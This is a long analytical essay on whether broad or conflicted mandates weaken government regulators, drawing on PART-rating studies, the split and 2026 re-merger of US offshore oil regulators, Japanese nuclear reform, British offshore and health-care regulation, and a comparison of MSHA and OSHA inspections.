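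Chun and Rainey separated four kinds of ambiguity. A mission may be hard to understand, hard to turn into instructions or hard to evaluate, or it may leave officials unsure which goal comes first. They examined how each kind related to managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality, controlling for many other features of the agencies. They found that agencies did worse on all four measures when their goals were hard to turn into instructions or hard to evaluate. Agencies with unclear priorities tended to have lower managerial effectiveness, but Chun and Rainey reported no such link with the other three measures.

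Chun and Rainey found the weaker pattern for uncertainty about priorities, the problem that extra duties would most directly create. This slightly weakens the argument that broad mandates do harm by confusing staff. An agency could reduce the other problems without giving up any programmes, by writing clearer instructions and deciding in advance what would count as success.

Jung (2009) checked whether OMB's judgement might be responsible for such findings. He calculated how often programmes at 97 federal agencies achieved their goals, a measure that depended less on an examiner's opinion. Programmes with vague targets, vague deadlines or goals that were hard to evaluate did worse on both this measure and OMB's ratings. This makes it more believable that vague goals harm performance, but a programme's goals can be vague or precise whether its agency is narrow or broad.

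### Why structure may not be to blame

Even when staff were equally clear about their goals, multiple-purpose regulators scored about 8 points lower in most of the comparisons. In his book, Carrigan still defends combining some purposes in one regulator, because people with conflicting goals may have to coordinate their work.

An agency with competing goals can put its regulators in a separate division, which makes their purpose clearer but coordination with the rest of the agency harder. Carrigan (2018) models this trade-off formally in *Clarity or collaboration*. In the model, the need for coordination can outweigh the harm from keeping competing goals together.

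Carrigan found that regulatory programmes at the 38 agencies scored 49.0 on average, while their other programmes scored 48.2. This counts against critics' usual complaint that multiple-purpose regulators generally sacrifice regulation to their other work. Individual agencies may still treat their duties unevenly, because if some neglect regulation and others neglect grants or services, the differences would cancel out in the averages.

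Political pressure may also determine which duty an agency favours. Carrigan, who studied the American offshore oil regulator, attributes its emphasis on drilling mainly to pressure from politicians and the public rather than to conflict within the agency.

### Biased ratings

The largest visible bias in the ratings was political. If one agency was more conservative than another by about the gap between the Department of the Interior and the Department of Labor, it tended to score 11 points higher on results, a larger difference than the penalty for being a multiple-purpose regulator. OMB worked for a Republican president, so its examiners may have been kinder to conservative agencies, or the administration may have managed those agencies better. *Government Reform, Political Ideology, and Administrative Burden* (2013) found that managers in liberal agencies were also more likely to say that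 PART took significant time and burdened them. Their lower scores probably did not come from ignoring PART, because *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* (Lewis and Moynihan, 2012) found that respondents in liberal agencies reported more effort across the agency.

Political bias is unlikely to have produced the gap between multiple-purpose regulators and other agencies. It would distort the comparison only if these regulators were also more liberal or more conservative than the other agencies, and the gap was 9.0 points before Carrigan controlled for politics and budgets and 9.5 afterwards. He also considered whether examiners marked regulation harshly because it is hard to prove that a rule prevented something. The agencies that only regulated had the highest average, which suggests that examiners did not, although there were only 11 of these agencies.

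Delegation is harder to rule out as an explanation. *National Performance Mandates and Intergovernmental Collaboration* (Stalebrink, 2009) found that programmes scored lower when the federal government passed money and responsibility to other levels of government. American regulators often rely on the states to enforce federal rules. If multiple-purpose regulators do this more than other agencies, delegation may explain some of their low scores. Carrigan controlled for politics, budgets and departments, but not separately for delegation.

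A good rating can also be misleading about an agency's value to the public. PART compared programmes only with their own goals, so a regulator could score well while efficiently destroying an industry, as the Cato Institute review points out. *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance* (Krause, 2025) observes that an agency may also look bad because of events it does not control. Krause has developed a new measure of how well federal agencies function internally. Repeating Carrigan's comparison with this measure would show whether the gap depends on PART.

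### Does poor performance come first?

An agency's performance may also affect its structure. If governments break up the worst-performing broad agencies, those that remain will perform better on average than broad agencies usually do. Carrigan argues that his figures would then understate the harm of combining duties. He adds that the best-known reorganisations of the period, after the financial crisis and the Gulf oil spill, came too late to affect his data.

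Other kinds of selection would make having several programmes look more harmful than it is. A government may try rules, grants and loans together because a problem has resisted each of them alone. The agency responsible would then have several programmes and disappointing results, even if no other way of organising it would have worked better. In a companion paper, Chun and Rainey found that most kinds of goal ambiguity were related to competing demands, the complexity of the policy problem and whether an agency was a regulator. Lee (2006) studied 115 federal agencies and linked goal ambiguity to the attention they received from Congress, the president and the media. Agencies with unclear goals may therefore have harder jobs or face more political demands.

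Politicians may want an agency to be inefficient. Carrigan cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who argued that a slow agency is easier for politicians to control. If politicians give conflicting duties to the agencies they trust least and interfere more with those agencies, the interference could cause the poor results.

Following the same agencies as they gained or lost duties would help separate these explanations, but PART does not allow this because OMB updated only some of its ratings each year. Carrigan writes that his regressions suggest separating the two kinds of work would raise the average multiple-purpose regulator's score by 20 per cent. That is too strong, because the figure comes from comparing different agencies with different jobs, and splitting a regulator might not produce that gain.

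### Separate agencies in other countries

Since the 1980s many governments have moved tasks from ministries to semi-autonomous agencies, a policy called agencification. The Hertie School's *public sector agencies and value for money* explains that supporters expected greater freedom to make these bodies more efficient, improve services and reduce political influence. The reform usually narrows a body's remit and gives its managers more freedom, so any effect could come from either change or both.

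*Agencification and Public Sector Performance* (Overman and van Thiel, 2016) compared 20 countries and found that agencification had a negative effect on both the output and the efficiency of the public sector. *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending* (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2020) found instead that agencification improved value for money by 2.8 per cent on average, or €1.7 billion over the decade, though the effects differed between countries and between measures. It used administrative records from Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for 2006 to 2016, and quasi-experimental methods, which try to imitate an experiment with existing data.

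Both findings could be right. A separate agency may spend its own budget better while making work for the ministries and agencies that have to coordinate with it. The agency's spending records would show the saving, and figures for the whole public sector would include the extra work. But countries with struggling public sectors may also have been the most eager to create agencies, and it is hard to tell from a comparison of 20 countries whether this or harm done by the agencies explains the result.

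Findings on financial supervision also conflict. Some countries have one supervisor for banks, insurers and securities firms, while others have a separate body for each. *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (Martin Čihák and Richard Podpiera, 2006) found that full integration was associated with better supervision of insurance and securities and more consistency between sectors. *The Economic Crisis: Did Financial Supervision Matter?* (Donato Masciandaro, Rosaria Vega Pansini and Marc Quintyn, 2011) found that countries with more unified supervision had less resilient economies in the crisis that began in 2007. The first study measured the quality of supervision, while the second measured economic resilience, which also depends on trade, public debt and house prices. Countries with large financial industries may have had more reason to unify their supervisors and also more to lose in a financial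 crisis.

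## What happened when regulators were split up or merged?

Taking safety work away from a body that also promoted the industry seems to have helped in Japanese nuclear power and British offshore oil. The United States did the same to its nuclear and offshore regulators, with less benefit. Merging bodies whose duties didn't conflict has also gone badly, as in English health care. Most of these reorganisations followed a disaster and came with new rules, new money and new leaders, which could also explain the results.

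### The American nuclear regulator

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power in the United States and licensed its reactors. Critics had complained since the 1960s that its safety programmes were too weak to prevent a serious accident or limit the harm from one. As Carrigan describes, Congress responded with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety and a separate research agency responsible for promoting nuclear power. Congress acted before any disaster, so any improvement after the split is less likely to be regression to the mean than in the later cases.

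In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory staff, who brought their habits with them. The split ended the legal conflict at once, but four years was evidently too short to change how they worked.

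No American reactor has had such a serious accident since. The split may be part of the reason, but after 1979 the NRC also tightened its rules on training and control rooms, and the industry founded its own safety institute. The accident could have led to both changes even without the split.

More recent critics have complained that the NRC is too slow. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. This looks like the tunnel vision Wilson described. The NRC can't have been the only obstacle to new reactors, though, because orders were already collapsing in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand slowed and building costs rose.

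### The Minerals Management Service

Before 1982, two American agencies oversaw offshore oil. One leased tracts of seabed, while the US Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected royalties. According to Carrigan, the two agencies argued over jurisdiction, and oil companies removed oil without reporting it. The Geological Survey was a scientific body and neglected royalty collection. The interior secretary, James Watt, therefore put leasing, safety and revenue into one new agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). According to the Cato Institute, the merger won wide approval, including from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

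On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. A month later Ken Salazar, then interior secretary, announced he would break up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because its missions conflicted. By October 2011 it had become three bodies: a revenue office, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leased the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

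Investigators for the presidential commission on the spill found no evidence that ethical lapses had helped cause the blowout, though critics had plenty of evidence that MMS was too close to the industry. In a blog post, *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention*, offshoreenergy (2011) complained that hardly anyone had noticed this conclusion. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that nine employees of a programme that sold oil for the government had accepted gifts from oil companies. They worked in the revenue division, which did not inspect rigs. A second report, in 2010, described inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana going hunting and fishing with people from the industry. One employee explained that the inspectors and the oil workers had grown up in the same towns. Lake Charles was one of five district offices in the Gulf, and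 the conduct there had ended by 2007.

Carrigan separates two conflicts that most critics treated as one. The first was between collecting revenue and enforcing safety. Bob Graham, a co-chairman of the presidential commission, said revenue had consistently come before safety at MMS, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. Carrigan found little sign of this. The revenue and offshore divisions had different offices, tasks and procedures, and their main problem was too little coordination, which made the auditors' work harder. Critics also objected that Congress let MMS fund part of its budget from rents on leases not yet producing oil. But Congress fixed the amount in advance, well below what the rents brought in, so MMS had no budgetary reason to go easy on drillers.

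The second conflict arose because the same division both leased the seabed and policed it. Carrigan accepts that this one was real, but notes that it could just as well have led MMS to neglect leasing. He argues that MMS favoured drilling because both parties in Congress, successive presidents and much of the public wanted more oil.

His evidence includes the subjects of the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Between 1982 and 1993, these hearings covered the environment or regulation 59 times and oil exploration or tract leasing 51 times, counting hearings on two subjects twice. Between 1998 and 2009, the totals were 13 and 32. All 13 concerned the environment, so MMS staff did not testify at any hearing on offshore regulation in those twelve years. In 1995, Congress suspended royalties on new deep-water leases. The average depth of Gulf oil production increased by less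 than four feet a month in the five years before that law and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after. A 2006 law ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres within a year. Public opinion moved in the same direction. In 1991, Americans who told Gallup that the environment should come before economic growth outnumbered those who said the opposite by almost four to one, but by early 2010 slightly more people chose growth.

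Carrigan's figures on budgets are less persuasive. From 1996 to 2009 the budgets of the two programmes most concerned with finding and leasing oil grew by 3.7 per cent a year, and the regulatory programme's by only 2.3 per cent. But the first two had been cut much more deeply before 1996, so over the life of MMS money shifted towards safety. In 1983 the leasing and environmental programme had $22.2 million more than the regulatory programme, adjusted for inflation, and by 2009 it had slightly less.

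The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential inquiry, put more blame on the agency's structure, concluding that its mix of duties had confused its goals and made it more vulnerable to outside pressure. But the Commission's examples also support Carrigan's argument. Under several administrations, MMS tried to make companies adopt a documented safety management system, and the industry successfully resisted. MMS also proposed collecting more data on accidents, but dropped the idea after the White House budget office agreed with the companies that it would cost too much. A separate safety agency would have had to send its proposals to the same budget office.

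The two accounts are compatible, because an agency with a conflict of interest may find it harder to resist outside pressure. But the timing suggests that politics mattered more. The government adopted the safety management rule in September 2010, when one organisation still handled both leasing and safety. After 11 deaths and the largest offshore spill in American history, ministers and Congress wanted stricter regulation, and the organisation was able to deliver it before it was split.

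### The successors, separate and then reunited

BSEE had a narrower mandate and far less conflict than MMS, but it was slow to improve. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before the spill. It had no criteria for when to warn a company and when to fine it, which left operators unsure what to expect. BSEE had also reversed one of its own reforms. In 2011 it had made regional environmental staff report to a national division so that managers focused on oil production could not overrule them, but in 2015 it put these staff back under regional directors. BSEE could not show that it had assessed the risks of this change.

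A year later GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government activities. In 2016 BSEE also had to halt its trial of a new kind of inspection aimed at the most dangerous facilities. BSEE officials told GAO that headquarters had not made proper use of regional staff who had tried similar inspections before and could have spotted the faults. These failures were ordinary management problems, not the result of competing mandates, and BSEE did eventually deal with most of them. GAO later marked all nine of its 2016 recommendations as implemented, although some took until 2020 or 2021.

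Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, judged that the break-up had done little to change how the government managed oil and gas. He suggested that a symbolic reform can delay more serious action until the public has lost interest. An academy's outside review, reported in *Petroleum News*, supported keeping BSEE independent but found that BSEE and BOEM still depended on each other and needed a way to take their disagreements to senior managers.

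In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would reunite the two bureaus. Officials promised faster permits (Associated Press, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil*, 2026). The offshore industry's trade association said that two overlapping agencies could cause inconsistency and delay, while an environmental group called the plan a handout to oil companies. On 10 July Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, signed the order that created the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Senior Democrats had already asked for an investigation, saying the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

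The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, objects to duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff in two bureaus that already shared buildings. It keeps the safety rules adopted since 2010 and leaves revenue collection in its separate office. The presidential commission on the disaster blamed BP and its contractors for the immediate causes, but it also found that mixing duties had weakened the regulator. The order is therefore only partly right to claim that reviews traced the root causes mainly to companies' operational failures rather than to the way MMS was organised.

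Carrigan found little harm from combining revenue with safety, but found that leasing and safety conflicted. If he is right, the department has kept the less important separation and given up the more important one. Leasing and safety were also the duties that most needed coordination, which is the best argument for the merger. Political pressure for drilling is strong again. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, notes that a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades. A separate BSEE would have faced that pressure too, but a dispute between two bureaus has to go to someone above both, whereas one director can settle it privately in the merged agency.

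### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, critics blamed this arrangement for the regulator's closeness to the power companies. In August 2011, the government initially planned to merge the regulator with an advisory commission and move it to the environment ministry. Parliament instead created a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions, and the law restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

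The new authority has been much stricter than the old one. It issued tougher standards in 2013 and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones. No Japanese reactor ran for almost two years, until August 2015. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath the building. These decisions show that the regulator was willing to impose very large costs on the industry, but they don't show whether reactors became safer.

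However, Japan changed several things at once. The regulator no longer had competing mandates, but it also gained independent commissioners and stronger rules, so the case bears on decision authority too. The public had also turned against nuclear power, and some courts and local governments independently blocked reactor restarts. Political opinion began to shift back toward nuclear power as imported fuel became more expensive. In 2023 Japan changed its law to let reactors run for more than 60 years, and the regulator endorsed the accompanying safety rules by four votes to one, an unusual split.

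### British offshore safety after Piper Alpha

Britain removed a similar conflict by moving a regulator into a broader body. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The Department of Energy both encouraged oil production and inspected the platforms. One of its inspectors had been on Piper Alpha weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections were too superficial to be of much use as a test of safety.

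On Cullen's recommendation, the government transferred responsibility for offshore safety in 1991 to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose inspectors already covered factories, farms, mines and chemical plants. HSE was not responsible for oil production, and it had engineers who understood similar hazards on land. An official committee had rejected the same transfer in 1980, although two members dissented.

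The North Sea has not had another platform disaster on that scale, but the transfer is only one possible reason. Operators also had to submit a "safety case", a document that identifies the main dangers on an installation and explains how the company will control them. The Department of Energy could in principle have introduced this requirement before the transfer, but had not. The government also paid for more inspectors, and oil companies spent heavily on safety equipment because they had seen the damage a fire could do. The American commission on the Gulf spill later recommended something similar to the safety case for the United States.

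HSE's breadth did no obvious harm, perhaps because it gave offshore work to a division of specialists. A general inspectorate that sent inspectors without offshore expertise to oil platforms might have done much worse. HSE has not suited every kind of regulation, since ministers took the Building Safety Regulator out of it in January 2026.

### Health care in England

In 2009 the British government merged three regulators, which covered health care, social care and the detention of mental patients, into the Care Quality Commission (CQC). None of the three had a duty to promote the services it inspected, so the merger broadened the regulator's mandate without adding much conflict between its duties. Ministers hoped the merger would save money and let one regulator follow patients as they moved between hospitals and care homes.

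The CQC began badly. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, reported in 2011 that the CQC had a smaller budget than its predecessors combined, and that inspections had fallen while its staff registered thousands of care providers under a new law. From 2013 the CQC appointed separate chief inspectors for hospitals, general practice and social care, each with specialist teams, and in 2017 the auditors found that it had improved. In 2023 it moved inspectors into mixed teams and applied one assessment framework to every kind of service. Penny Dash, a doctor and health service manager, reviewed the CQC for the government in 2024 and found that it was carrying out fewer than half as many inspections as before the pandemic. She also found that it had never rated about a fifth of the places it was supposed to rate, and that some of its hospital inspectors had never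 been inside a hospital before.

The CQC's mandate stayed broad while its performance rose and then fell. Its use of specialist teams best fits this pattern. The pandemic had also interrupted inspections and a new computer system had failed, so the mixed teams don't explain the whole decline. But a further review by Mike Richards, a former chief inspector of hospitals, recommended bringing back specialist inspectorates, and the CQC agreed. Neither Richards nor Dash proposed splitting it into the three original bodies.

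The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, remained a separate regulator. Ministers planned in 2004 to merge it with the regulator of human tissue, but gave up after a parliamentary committee objected. In 2010 they proposed dividing its work between the CQC and a research regulator, but they abandoned that plan in 2013 after most respondents to their consultation disagreed. The Authority has fewer than a hundred staff and can grant or refuse a clinic's licence without asking a minister. This makes it one of the few examples of a narrow regulator with a small, empowered team.

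Its best-known success was reducing multiple births from IVF. Twins and triplets are more likely than single babies to be born early and ill, and in about 2008 they accounted for roughly a quarter of IVF births. The Authority set clinics a maximum multiple birth rate, which it lowered over time, and encouraged them to transfer one embryo at a time. By 2019 the rate was about 6 per cent. Better methods of freezing embryos helped, and rates fell in other countries too. The Authority also has a much easier job than the CQC, because it oversees around a hundred clinics, most of which depend on their reputations, while the CQC inspects tens of thousands of services. The Authority's survival shows that people who knew its work valued it, but not that three small health regulators would have outperformed the CQC.

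### Water regulation in England

Before 1989, regional water authorities in England ran the sewage works and policed river pollution, including their own. The government separated these roles when it privatised the industry. Since then, Ofwat has regulated prices and investment, the Drinking Water Inspectorate has checked tap water, and the Environment Agency or its predecessor has dealt with pollution. Natural England, which protects wildlife, also has a role in regulation.

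This arrangement removed the worst conflict, but in 2025 a commission led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, concluded that it had left gaps. Each regulator made its own demands on companies, and nobody was responsible for deciding which should come first or whether the total was affordable. None of the regulators fully knew the condition of pipes and treatment works. Ofwat relied heavily on statistical comparisons between companies and had too few engineers to judge what a particular company needed. Cunliffe recommended a single regulator for England, with teams that each supervise particular companies. It would take in Ofwat, the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water work of the other two bodies.

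The government accepted the recommendation on the day the report came out, and a white paper in January 2026 confirmed the plan. The merger needs an act of Parliament, so the new regulator has no record to judge. The merger would remove the gaps between regulators, but a single body would then have to weigh lower bills against cleaner rivers. Cunliffe thought that several regulators had been making that choice by accident, and that one regulator could make it openly, with guidance from ministers.

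Fragmented regulation is one of several explanations for the sewage in English rivers. Governments cut funding for environmental enforcement by more than half during the 2010s. Ofwat had weak control over companies' debts for much of the period, and ministers wanted low bills. A single regulator with the same budget and instructions might have allowed much of the same pollution.

### What reorganising costs

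New letterheads and computer systems are only part of the cost of a reorganisation. In 2010 the National Audit Office examined 51 recent reorganisations of British government bodies and estimated that they had cost £780 million, or about £15 million each. The bodies seldom tracked the costs properly or set out measurable benefits, so nobody could tell whether the money had been well spent.

The staff time lost in a merger probably costs more than the direct spending. Suppose a regulator with a budget of £100 million spends £15 million on a merger, and for two years a tenth of its staff's effort goes into new job descriptions, pay scales and procedures. The lost work is worth another £20 million. To recover the £35 million within ten years, the merged body would have to become 3.5 per cent more efficient and stay that way. That is possible, but a second reorganisation after five years would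 wipe out much of the gain.

Second reorganisations are common. BSEE was two years old when it began another restructuring in October 2013, and it had not finished by early 2016. Ten years later, an Interior Department order gave the new Marine Minerals Administration nine months to settle its structure and told its staff to keep inspections going in the meantime. The order cites more than 12,000 inspections a year, so even a brief distraction could affect many of them. Carrigan thinks the continuing harm from poor coordination matters more than one-off disruptions of this kind. He warned in 2012 that separating leasing from safety could bring back the infighting that MMS was created to end.

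### Breadth or conflict?

| Reorganisation | Mandate breadth | Conflict with promoting the industry | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power, 1975 | Narrower | Removed | Promotional outlook persisted in 1979 |
| American offshore oil, 2010–11 | Narrower | Mostly removed | Old weaknesses persisted in 2016 |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Narrower | Removed | Much stricter decisions |
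| British offshore oil, 1991 | Broader | Removed | Stricter rules and no comparable disaster |
| English health care, 2009 | Broader | None before or after | Weak start, improvement, then decline |

Conflicts of interest explain these cases better than the breadth of the regulator's mandate does. Japan narrowed its regulator's mandate, while Britain moved its offshore inspectors into a broader body, but regulation became stricter in both countries after they took it away from the ministry that promoted the industry. If breadth were the main problem, the British move should have made regulation worse. The CQC, a broad regulator, failed without such a conflict, but its difficulties seem to have come more from asking the same inspectors to cover every service than from the number of services it covered.

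Removing a conflict was not enough in the two American cases. Britain and Japan also had a lasting political demand for stricter safety and new powers to go with it. Five cases, four of them chosen because something had gone wrong, can't establish how much each factor contributed. They also provide very little evidence about team size, because hardly any of the reformers made the teams smaller.

The 2026 merger of BSEE and BOEM in the United States may provide better evidence, since it restores the conflict between leasing and safety without changing the written rules. If the conflict alone does harm, inspectors should gradually issue fewer fines and halt fewer operations for the same kinds of violation. Researchers would have to account for the administration's enthusiasm for drilling, which could weaken enforcement even in a separate bureau. They could look for disagreements between the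 two agencies in the years just before the merger, and check whether the new agency settles similar disputes in favour of leasing more often.

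## How have narrow programmes fared against broad ones in workplace safety and the environment?

Narrow programmes usually cover their field more thoroughly than broad ones, but often because lawmakers also gave them inspection quotas, automatic monitoring or an easier problem. American mine inspectors must visit every working mine at least twice a year, while the average shop or factory could wait two centuries for a visit. Comparing bodies that exist side by side keeps the upheaval of a reorganisation from affecting the results, but these bodies do different jobs.

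### Mines and other workplaces

The United States has two federal agencies for workplace safety, both in the Department of Labor. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) covers mines and quarries. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers almost all other workplaces, from building sites to nursing homes, and shares the work with states that run their own inspectorates.

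The law requires MSHA to inspect each underground mine at least four times a year and each surface mine at least twice. OSHA has no such quota, and Congress bars it from enforcing its rules on most farms with ten or fewer workers. A mine inspector who finds a serious hazard can order the miners out until the company fixes it, whereas an OSHA inspector has to ask a court to stop the work.

MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* projects about 20,000 of these required inspections for 2026. MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health At A Glance* (2026) counts 12,568 mines, which makes 1.6 inspections per mine. The average is below two presumably because many quarries open for only part of the year. For other workplaces, OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* plans 20,855 federal inspections in 2026 and expects another 38,642 by the states. The department's inspector general, quoted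 by Barab (2026), puts the number of worksites at 11.6 million, so the chance of an inspection in any one year is

59,497 / 11,600,000 ≈ 0.5 per cent,

or one visit every 195 years.

| | Mines | Other workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 12,568 | About 11.6 million |
| Federal agency's total staff, 2026 | 1,635 | 1,639 |
| Sites per inspector | About 10 | About 6,700 |
| Workers per inspector | About 270 | About 84,000 |
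| Inspections per 100 sites per year | About 160 | About 0.5 |
| Inspector can stop work | Yes | Only through a court |

The figures per inspector count state inspectors for other workplaces and all enforcement staff for mines, including some managers. This makes mines look slightly better staffed with inspectors than they are, but the difference is still very large. The two federal agencies have almost the same number of staff, so the comparison is relevant to mandate breadth and decision authority but does not support the case for small teams.

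Frequent inspections did not require a separate agency, however. Congress introduced the quota for coal mines in 1969, when the inspectors still worked for the Department of the Interior, which also promoted mining. A 1977 law created MSHA and moved mine safety to the Department of Labor. Congress could in principle set an inspection quota for foundries or sawmills and have OSHA carry it out.

The quota seems to have protected mine inspections from budget cuts. MSHA's total staff fell by 24 per cent between 2017 and 2026, but its enforcement staff was about the same size in 2026 as in 2022. OSHA had less protection, and the number of its inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, later counted 618, as EHS Today's *Workplace Death,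 Injury Rates Still Too High* reports. OSHA carried out 30,283 inspections in 2025, about half the yearly average for the 1980s given in ISHN's *White House opens OSHA budget battle*. It planned to cut inspections by almost a third the next year.

A quota also gives an agency a reason to exaggerate. National Law Review's *MSHA Faces Significant Challenges* reports that the inspector general found MSHA had missed nearly 1,600 mandatory inspections between 2018 and 2021 while claiming almost complete coverage. If MSHA was required to make about 20,000 inspections a year, it missed about 2 per cent. In 2026 the inspector general also criticised the agency for dropping the inspection requirement at 176 mines, according to AIHA's *OIG to Audit Mine Rescue Response, Workplace Violence Efforts* (2026).

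OSHA's breadth has, by its own account, slowed its investigations of safety cases. It protects workers from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing under 25 laws, and 24 of these concern other subjects, such as airlines, nuclear power and securities. OSHA says that these 24 laws produce about 30 per cent of its retaliation complaints. It made these claims in a budget request that had to justify moving responsibility for the 24 laws to another office, so they are hardly neutral. OSHA had also made progress without the move. In 2025 it set up special teams for old cases, and the average age of a pending case fell from 187 days to 151.

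The two regulators look more alike on deaths, the outcome that matters most. Accidental deaths among miners fell by 88 per cent, from 242 in 1978 to 28 in the 2025 fiscal year. Deaths across all American workplaces fell by 61 per cent, from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 in 2023, according to OSHA. But mining employs far fewer people than it did in 1978, while the whole workforce has roughly doubled since 1970. The risk to the average miner therefore fell by less than 88 per cent, and the risk to the average worker by about 80 per cent. Both groups also benefited from changes that had little to do with inspectors, as coal production moved from underground to surface mines and workers in general moved from factories to offices.

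Short-term changes are even weaker evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026) reports that the mining injury rate reached a ten-year low in calendar year 2025, while deaths rose. With around 30 deaths a year, chance alone often moves the total by five or six in either direction.

### What an inspection achieves

The best evidence on inspections comes from broad agencies, because some of them have chosen workplaces to inspect at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries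 fell by 26 per cent. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business. The inspectors worked for California's state agency, which, like OSHA, covers many industries.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied federal OSHA, which had used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. They found that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented, excluding employers' spending on repairs.

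The researchers' pre-specified analysis gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, reports that being chosen in the lottery reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over about four years. Among workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries each, which raises the cost per injury prevented to about $4,250. A difference this large would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time if inspections had no effect. Part of the gap between this result and the earlier figure of 2.4 probably arises because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike. The figure of 2.4 may still be somewhat too high, because researchers have more freedom when they choose an analysis after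 seeing the data.

OSHA tended to inspect workplaces with bad records, but a factory that had many accidents three years ago may have fixed its machines since. Using machine learning, Johnson and his colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by visiting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Visiting those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In their Regulatory Review article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers estimate that better targeting could have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over a decade.

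Better targeting could therefore do about as much good as doubling this part of the inspectorate. But OSHA can target only the inspections it plans itself, and 70 to 80 per cent of its inspections respond to complaints, accidents and other events. An experiment with pollution inspectors in India suggests that inspectors may also know things about a site that are not in the data.

MSHA has less choice over where it inspects, since it must visit safe mines as well as dangerous ones. Kniesner and Leeth (2003), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, doubted that all these visits were worth the money. They calculated that MSHA's enforcement budget for coal was more than 400 times OSHA's per site and more than 150 times OSHA's per worker. Tougher enforcement across a mining district clearly reduced injuries in only one of the more than 200 versions they ran of a statistical model of injuries in underground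 coal mines. Even using that version, they estimated that miners would gain almost 700,000 years of life if the government moved a quarter of the enforcement money to health programmes such as heart screening.

Every underground mine in the study already received four inspections a year, so Kniesner and Leeth were measuring the effect of extra enforcement, and their results do not show that mines would be equally safe without inspectors. A factory's first inspection in decades may well do more good than a mine's fifth in one year. Their model also counts injuries of every kind and provides little evidence about explosions, which are rare but can kill dozens of people at once.

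If extra visits to mines add little, an inspectorate with a broad mandate over all workplaces could save more lives by moving some inspectors out of mining. But the same freedom would let it neglect mines in the years between disasters, which the quota exists to prevent.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Methane caught fire, and the explosion spread through the tunnels, fuelled by coal dust that the company should have cleared or covered with crushed stone. The mine's regulator oversaw only mining, inspected frequently and could stop work. In 2009 its inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders at Upper Big Branch, and they ordered miners out of part of the mine 48 times.

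The owner, Massey Energy, was responsible for most of what went wrong. Its staff warned miners underground when inspectors arrived, and it kept some hazards out of the official safety records. A jury later convicted its chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to break safety rules.

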